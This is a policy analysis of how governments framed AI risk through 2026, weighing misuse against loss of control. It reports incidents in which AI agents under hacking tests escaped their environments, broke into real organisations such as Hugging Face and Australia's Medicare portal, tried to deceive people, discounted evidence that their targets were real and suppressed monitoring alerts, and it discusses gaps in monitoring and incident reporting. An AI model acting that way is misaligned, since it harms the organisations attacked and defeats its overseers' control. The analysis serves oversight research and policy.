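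By the end of 2026, loss of control had become the British government's main concern about AI. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, the institute said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He then proposed four principles for an international agreement, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can step in when it goes wrong. The fourth includes keeping AI away from "bad actors".

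British officials narrowed the institute's remit by removing bias and freedom of speech, but they kept loss of control and later gave it more attention. Both the current and previous governments had acknowledged that risk, according to the House of Lords Library, so a change of government doesn't explain why officials kept it.

Developers' safeguards probably didn't cause the name change either. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, three months after the change, and Kyle explained the change by saying the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. The word "security" may even have helped researchers working on loss of control, because a minister could defend their work as protecting the country. That might have been harder if the same body also judged what counts as bias.

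### The American institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute concentrated on misuse even before Trump returned to office. In 2024 it published draft guidance for developers on managing misuse risk. The draft covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. CDT and Data & Society, two organisations concerned with technology and civil rights, responded that it explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false information generated by a model).

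Deception seems to have changed meaning between Biden's order, where it was a way for a model to evade human control, and the next year's draft guidance, where it was something a person might use a model for. The guidance was about misuse, so this change may not mean much. Still, when the institute had to turn a broad definition into detailed instructions, it began with the dangers of people misusing models.

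In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This is the closest any government has come to saying it would judge risks by how easily they can be demonstrated. A strict reading would exclude the risk that a model that behaves well in every test will behave badly later. However, the department gave hacking and weapons only as examples, so loss of control could also qualify once someone had demonstrated it.

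Other signs suggested that the administration had not dropped the subject. Its AI Action Plan, published the following month, called for research into interpreting and controlling AI systems. In July 2026 CAISI's head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

In 2024 the government also set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measuring AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in May 2026 NIST took "Safety" out of the consortium's name and divided its work among six groups. One group deals with chemical and biological security and none is specifically about loss of control, which fits the narrowing argument. But another group deals with bias, which a body concerned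 only with weapons and hacking would have dropped.

CAISI's larger problem was that officials could ignore it, since no official or company has a legal duty to listen to it. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department took the model offline in June 2026, but in Transformer's assessment the results had little influence on the decision. The White House removed one CAISI director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and the next resigned after three months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

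These weaknesses affect the testing office's work on every danger, including those that are easy to check. If officials had become preoccupied with what they could test, they would presumably have given the office more money and influence.

The safeguards are an unlikely cause here too. Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two weeks before the Commerce Department announced CAISI, and Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order in January. The announcement had more to do with the new administration's dislike of regulation. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and rules.

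### The order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created the legal term "covered frontier model". The White House based it on the NSA's classified threshold, which concerns "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or models that evade human control.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security. It uses "safety" for matters such as aligning a model with human values, and "security" for matters such as protecting AI from outside attack. Judged by definitions, this is the clearest case of narrowing, because Biden's order listed three dangerous abilities and Trump's listed one.

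But this narrowing doesn't fit the argument about legibility. If officials had kept only the dangers they knew how to check, they would have kept weapons, which have specialist agencies, decades-old treaties and, at the NNSA, staff who had already helped build a classifier. The order looks more like a response to AI models' growing skill at hacking, which Anthropic's Mythos had demonstrated. Most of it is about protecting government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities from that kind of attack, and it contains nothing about developers' misuse safeguards.

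The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed the order as a foundation but wanted officials to build on it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O’Brien's collection of its researchers' views, Theo Bearman argued that the threshold should also take account of CBRN weapons and of a model's ability to speed up AI research autonomously, because otherwise the government might not notice other dangers until they had materialised.

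O'Brien was concerned about models that a company never intends to release. The voluntary 30-day review comes just before a model goes to outside partners, so a model that stays inside the company might never be reviewed. This gap matters much more for loss of control than for misuse, because a company may give its strongest internal models access to its own code and computers, while outsiders can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it.

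In some cases, a hacking threshold would also catch models that are dangerous without being misused. A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts unasked, and the NSA's test needn't distinguish between the two. The threshold also doesn't limit what officials look for once they have a model to examine, so they could use the 30 days to test whether it deceives its overseers. But a model could also evade control through persuasion or by quietly sabotaging its developer's research, and a hacking test might not reveal either ability.

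Three days after the order, Trump sent the national-security agencies a memorandum about their own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". So the administration did care about control when the government was the customer. It may have been as concerned about suppliers as about misaligned models, since the Pentagon had just spent months fighting Anthropic over who decides what a military model will refuse to do.

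Nobody outside the process can tell how narrow the scheme is in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that classified criteria do not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard, and that a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. The rest of the framework is also secret. On 13 October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

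De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret. But a developer should be able to find out what makes a model "covered", how long a review can last, who chooses the companies that get early access, how to appeal, and what the public will learn. Export controls show that this is possible, because officials have for decades published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

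Developers are supposed to show officials how their safeguards work, but the secrecy keeps them from seeing what officials are looking for. A developer that wanted credit for its work on loss of control would not know whether the framework gives any. It would know that the review begins with hacking, and that the government shut down a model over a hacking bypass ten days after the order. That gives developers a good reason to spend any additional money on cyber safeguards, even if no official intended it.

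### The senators' framework of 2024

In April 2024, two years before Trump's order, four senators proposed a stronger scheme with similar limits. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote a framework for what they called extreme AI risks, which would have covered models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers would have had to notify the government when they began work on such a model, protect it from theft, and get a licence before releasing it.

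The licence was to depend only on whether the model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Suppose an examiner found that the misuse classifiers were excellent but that the model lied to its developer about its own actions. Unless the lying made one of those four threats more likely, the examiner would have had no ground to refuse the licence. A narrow mandate could do the most harm in cases like this, where the law stops an agency from acting on what it finds.

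The senators had reason to keep the list short, since members of both parties could agree that terrorists should not get help with nerve agents but were divided over bias and misinformation. A licence also needs a standard that an examiner can apply, and in 2024 very few people could have said what would prove that a model was under control.

Developers' safeguards can't have caused this narrowing, because the strong ones didn't exist yet. The senators wanted the law to make companies build them. Companies may still have influenced which dangers the senators chose, since their safety policies already emphasized weapons and hacking. But those policies often covered autonomous behaviour too, so the senators chose a shorter list than the one available to them. Congress did not adopt the senators' framework.

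### Laws that name loss of control

Other governments, and the US government in 2023, put loss of control in the same list as weapons and hacking.

| Measure | Weapons and hacking | Evading human control |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts; "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
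| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | CBRN attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Use of a CBRN weapon; a serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention | A model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" |

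The New York wording comes from the law's list of incidents developers must report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's.

Biden's order also addressed the worry that good safeguards would distract officials. A model met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model "even if" the developer gave it to users with technical safeguards against the dangerous abilities. A company therefore could not escape scrutiny over weapons or loss of control by adding a strong classifier.

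How a government chooses which models to examine also affects how broad its concerns can be. All four measures rely largely on the amount of computation used in training. De Mooy puts the earlier federal threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the EU's at 10²⁵. She explains that computation is a crude guide to danger, because efficient training can stay under the limit and later adjustments can make a model far more capable. But a computation threshold isn't tied to any particular danger, so officials can test a model that crosses it for anything, whereas Trump's order requires them to find a particular ability first.

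Although these definitions give the dangers equal weight, developers don't have to produce equally good evidence about each. Under Biden's order, companies had to give the government the results of their red-teaming. Until NIST wrote standard guidance, this meant the results of any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to acquire, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could replicate itself. Self-replication tests are relevant to loss of control, but they measure only what a model can do, so a company could satisfy the order without any evidence about whether its model was inclined to escape. When Trump revoked the order, NIST's guidance on misuse was still a draft, and NIST had no equivalent guidance on models evading control.

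The EU's code is the most demanding. Companies that sign it must evaluate their largest models for all four dangers it names (the fourth is large-scale manipulation), normally with help from independent evaluators. They must also explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The evaluations can cover a model's "propensities" as well as its abilities. The propensities the code lists include seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

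Even so, the code emphasises what developers can measure. A signatory must set measurable levels of risk in advance, defined by the model's abilities, and may also include its propensities. For weapons, ability is most of what an official needs to know, since some people will always want to misuse a model. For loss of control, a developer could argue that its model is not yet capable enough to escape, and postpone the harder question of whether it would try. That argument is sound as long as the model lacks the ability, but it gets weaker with each new generation.

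California requires much less testing and more disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state doesn't specify a test for any of them. The law's text gives slightly more attention to loss of control than to weapons, because the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use.

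The reporting rules are also uneven. In California, developers must report a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The developer will usually be the one who judges what "materially" means. New York's main addition is a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

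Lawmakers can fairly easily name a danger that they can't yet measure. They find it harder to say what would prove that a company has dealt with it, and California and New York largely avoid this problem by asking companies to describe their own methods. As with weapons safeguards, an official can more easily check whether a company followed its procedure than whether the procedure works.

The breadth of the definitions may have more to do with who wrote them than with what was easy to check. Independent experts drafted the EU's code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups and also led the international report behind Kyle's warning about the models themselves. Developers' work on misuse doesn't seem to have prevented broad definitions. Anthropic, which had published more about its weapons safeguards than any other company, endorsed California's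 bill, including the part about models that evade control.

### Bias and everyday harms

Some critics think all of these lists leave out the harms people are most likely to meet. CDT and Data & Society made this case in their 2024 response to the American draft guidance, arguing that excluding bias would signal to developers that misuse falling mainly on marginalised groups matters less. They also thought it would produce worse safeguards against the dangers still on the list, because bias is hard to separate from those dangers. For example, sexual images made without consent disproportionately depict women, and different kinds of online fraud target different age groups.

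The usual answer is that a body can specialise without denying that other problems exist. Kyle pointed to separate British programmes on fairness and on checking AI systems before organisations use them. That answer holds only if the other programmes have enough money and authority. Birtwhistle thought it unclear whether the government still had a serious plan for these harms.

The difficulty of measuring bias can't explain why governments set it aside. US federal agencies have used a simple test for hiring discrimination, the four-fifths rule, since 1978. If an AI system shortlists 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, and anything below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination. Few AI safety tests are as easy to run or as familiar to officials, who also don't have to guard against a model concealing the result.

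Politics is a better explanation. Kyle said the institute's scientists are not politicians and so should not decide what counts as bias. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guidance on AI risks. Neither government suggested that good weapons safeguards had made bias less urgent.

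Governments have also returned to some of the excluded subjects under other names. The British institute's 2025 agenda includes research on people's emotional attachment to chatbots, overreliance on AI, and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. The EU's code includes bias in its list of propensities. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI can pursue other everyday harms under consumer law without calling them AI safety.

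The most relevant part of the complaint for misuse safeguards is about the people they wrongly block. CDT and Data & Society warned that automated filters often remove images of LGBTQ+ people disproportionately, and that new tools for detecting abuse could repeat the error. A weapons classifier might similarly refuse some groups of legitimate users more often than others, perhaps because of how they phrase questions in a second language. An agency that checks only how many dangerous requests the classifier stops would not detect this disparity.

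## How governments classed the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a government institute found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations without anyone intending it. The harm looked like ordinary hacking, which governments have laws and agencies to deal with, but it was caused by a model going beyond its instructions, which governments knew much less about. Officials could be expected to treat these events simply as hacking if work on misuse had narrowed their idea of AI safety, and to notice the different cause if that work had prepared them for loss of control.

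### What the agents did

The largest known attack was on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when the agents escaped from a test environment meant to contain them. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for the test's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, which investigated separately, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. On either account, the agents were trying to do well in a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

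Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

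The British case went further in that the agents tried to deceive people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Nine of those were apparently among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs. The runs were not independent, though, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity and some agents reused accounts that others had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. Anthropic's rate of about one incident in 47,000 runs isn't comparable, since its models could reach the internet only by accident, while UK AISI deliberately provided access.

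All these break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers and governments run largely to judge the risk of misuse. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was running with reduced safeguards. The break-ins are therefore poor evidence of how well misuse safeguards work, but they show that testing for misuse can create a risk of loss of control.

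Whether the break-ins were themselves losses of control depends on how strictly one applies the condition that people can't readily stop the system. People could stop these agents once they noticed the behaviour. UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun about three days earlier.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the agreement, each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, has an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and makes an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

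The first layer covers misuse and misalignment in the same sentence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The listed areas are standard misuse categories, while the promise about hacking concerns what a model does without being asked.

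The accord treats the break-ins as a failure of control but describes that failure as an intrusion. If a model secretly sabotaged its developer's research without entering a forbidden system, only the general promise that the technology "behaves as intended" would cover the sabotage. An auditor would find it much easier to check for unauthorised access than to tell whether that promise had been kept.

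The accord is weak in other ways. Trump called it "morally binding", and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common method of testing. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). That same month he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

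AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article hostile to the large developers, argues that the accord required nothing new of the signatories because they all already had all four layers. This seems too dismissive of the outside checks, since Anthropic and OpenAI both gave evaluators much deeper access in the seven weeks after signing, though they may have planned to do so anyway.

### California's suit

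California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, treated the Hugging Face attack as the work of a careless manufacturer. When he sued OpenAI on 16 November, he said the law forbids building or testing dangerous things without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy" (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

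The state makes two claims, neither of which depends on a law specific to AI. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

California's 2025 AI law requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The break-in hurt nobody, which may be one reason Bonta turned to older laws.

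Much of the evidence in the complaint, however, is about control. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These were not 80 successful attacks. The complaint also cites agents inside OpenAI that suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing alerts is a problem even if the agents did not break into anyone else's computers.

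On 20 September, after OpenAI had announced tighter security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. That delay is the most important part of the episode for anyone worried about loss of control, though an investigator looking only for damage might pass over the episode.

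Bonta had a good legal reason to avoid talk of rogue AI, because a company is easier to blame for something it should have foreseen. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Describing the failure as a loss of control can help a defendant by presenting it as an unsolved scientific problem shared by the whole industry, even though it may sound more alarming than an unsafe product.

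The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 violations and fined both named defendants for each, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order about how OpenAI tests its agents would probably matter more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

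AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, also opened an investigation into how several companies disclose and contain such incidents. If that report is right, federal officials were asking much the same questions as Bonta.

### Australia and Britain

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government began planning tougher rules.

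This was mainly a response to an intrusion into public data, and the three-month delay shows that the usual rules for intrusions fit poorly. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that held the exposed information to report the breach. That makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who won't report the crime. Here the intruder was an AI agent whose developer could examine its records, while the victim apparently didn't know about the intrusion. A rule written for uncontrolled agents would require the developer to report it.

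In August, after its own tests had gone wrong, UK AISI announced that it was analysing the incident as both a cybersecurity and an alignment problem. Its practical advice to the public was entirely about security. It said organisations should get the basics right and be careful with code from outside. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, UK AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, on the day it found the problem.

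The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough", and asked for real-time oversight and plans for responding to the unexpected (Infosecurity Magazine, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring, with the NCSC's support, before resuming most evaluations around 1 October.

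By 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was talking about human control of AI. He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the two directors of UK AISI warned, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in The Straits Times). Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.

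Burnham's account of present dangers was more conventional. The 10 Downing Street release discusses a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that seemed to have involved AI tools. The authorities had not established who was behind it, so it was not a known case of an uncontrolled agent. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

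Burnham treated existing attacks as intrusions and future AI systems as a threat to human control. The summer's break-ins belonged in both categories, but the release does not mention them.

### Proposals in Congress

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand the Hugging Face attack and prevent similar ones. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most sweeping bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

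This approach treats loss of control as the main danger. A better test environment would satisfy someone who sees the break-ins as a security problem, and might satisfy Bonta, but not someone who thinks companies should not build the system at all.

An emergency power to stop development is harder to classify, because officials could use it against a model that criminals had stolen as well as against one that was attacking people by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress on 30 November to let the government halt work on any model that had become too powerful to contain easily. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

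The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 restricted only foreigners' access. A similar order would not have stopped an American team from running an unreleased model inside a company, where OpenAI's agents were working when they escaped.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would fit loss of control into existing security practice. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would work inside AI companies, much as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

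### Why loss of control gained attention

Supporters of the political argument for misuse safeguards could cite this as evidence of carry-over, since governments that had spent years on weapons and hacking were now discussing AI systems that escape human control. But the break-ins alone might have led to the same discussion. The two explanations predict somewhat different events.

| What to look at | If misuse work brought the attention | If the break-ins brought it |
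|---|---|---|
| Who leads the response | Testing bodies and security agencies that already work with developers | Elected leaders, or whoever has legal power over the harm |
| Which tests officials rely on | Existing tests for weapons and hacking, perhaps adapted | Investigations of the break-ins |
| Whose warnings they cite | Developers with good safeguards, and the bodies that tested them | Victims, outside investigators and companies' admissions |
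| When attention grows | Gradually, starting before July 2026 | Sharply, after July 2026 |

The timing suggests that the break-ins prompted the change in Washington's policy. Trump's order of early June did not mention models that act without instructions. By the end of September he had signed an accord that did, and in October three federal agencies published a definition of a "control incident". No known improvement in developers' misuse safeguards explains the change. The companies' lobbying might explain it, since several spent September asking for federal oversight, but the break-ins made their case much stronger.

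Some of the interest predated the break-ins. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear stockpile. The programme would have examined loss of control as well as use of the models as weapons.

Britain offers better evidence that misuse work influenced government. UK AISI and the NCSC worked together after the July incident, and Burnham based his November warning on UK AISI's advice. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the advice drew on measurements of how long a hacking task AI could complete by itself. That length had been doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. These measurements were first used to judge how much a model could help a hacker,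 and were now being used as evidence of how soon people might lose control of AI.

A comparison with Australia suggests the same thing. Australia suffered a real intrusion into a government system, which its prime minister treated mostly as an intrusion. In Britain the agents did no known lasting harm, yet the government made human control its main international cause. One difference is that Britain had been testing models since 2023, while Australia announced its AI safety institute only in late 2025. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and Burnham may simply have been more interested in the subject. But if alarming incidents were enough to make a government worry about control, Australia should have been more worried than Britain.

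None of this means that developers' records on misuse made their warnings more credible. On the weekend before his speech, Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the same day. Anthropic had published far more evidence about its weapons safeguards than Google DeepMind had, so he more likely chose the two men because they ran leading companies than because their safeguards were good. Bonta cited OpenAI's statements, but as admissions against the company. Neither Burnham nor Bonta is known to have mentioned a company's record on misuse as a reason to believe its warnings.

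Trust mattered to the British tests, but it was the developers' trust in a government body, whereas the political argument requires governments to trust developers. UK AISI could switch off the classifiers on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the developers regarded it as a trusted partner. The tests then produced evidence about misalignment that embarrassed the developers.

The break-ins best explain why governments acted when they did, and institutions built partly to deal with misuse help explain how some governments responded. The stated reason for the American hazard scale, for instance, is the recent "string of near misses", but its design comes from nuclear and pathogen safety.

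Officials may also have paid attention for the simpler reason that these agents happened to hack. They already understood unauthorised access, so they could decide that something had gone wrong without first settling difficult questions about a model's motives. A case in which an agent did serious harm without breaking into anything would better test how far their concern extends. California's complaint about agents that suppressed monitoring alerts is an early sign that it extends beyond hacking, although that complaint came in a suit that began with a break-in.

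### What a security investigation can miss

Whether an intruder is a person or a runaway agent makes little difference at first to the victim, who has to shut off access, find out what was taken, and repair the flaw. Ordinary security practice worked fairly well in the British case. An automatic alert about unusual traffic exposed the problem, a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI conceded that these defences sometimes only narrowly worked, but its advice about basic security was sensible.

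But repairing the flaw does not change the agent. Anthropic's three models all entered real systems through the same kind of mistake in a test environment, so three breach reports might look nearly identical. Yet Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued attacking. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. A company deciding which model to release would need to know about that difference more than about the faulty network setting.

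Some incidents may not count as breaches. UK AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, so they didn't escape from their test environment. The alert went off because one of them sent data through Tor, an anonymity network. An agent that deceived the same people over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. An agent that sabotages research inside its own company may leave no outside victim to complain, and the company may have little reason to tell anyone. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

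Near misses are also easy to overlook. A security team may reasonably close a case once it has confirmed that an agent reached nothing valuable. But a harmless escape can be as informative about loss of control as a harmful one, since the difference may be only luck. OpenAI published 27 incidents but allegedly admitted more than 80 to California, which suggests how many can go unreported when a company decides for itself which ones to publish.

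A fuller incident report would record the agent's instructions, any sign that it knew its target was real, whether it stopped when told to, and how long it ran before anyone could intervene. Most of this is in the developer's logs, so a regulator that asks only the victim for a report will rarely see it.
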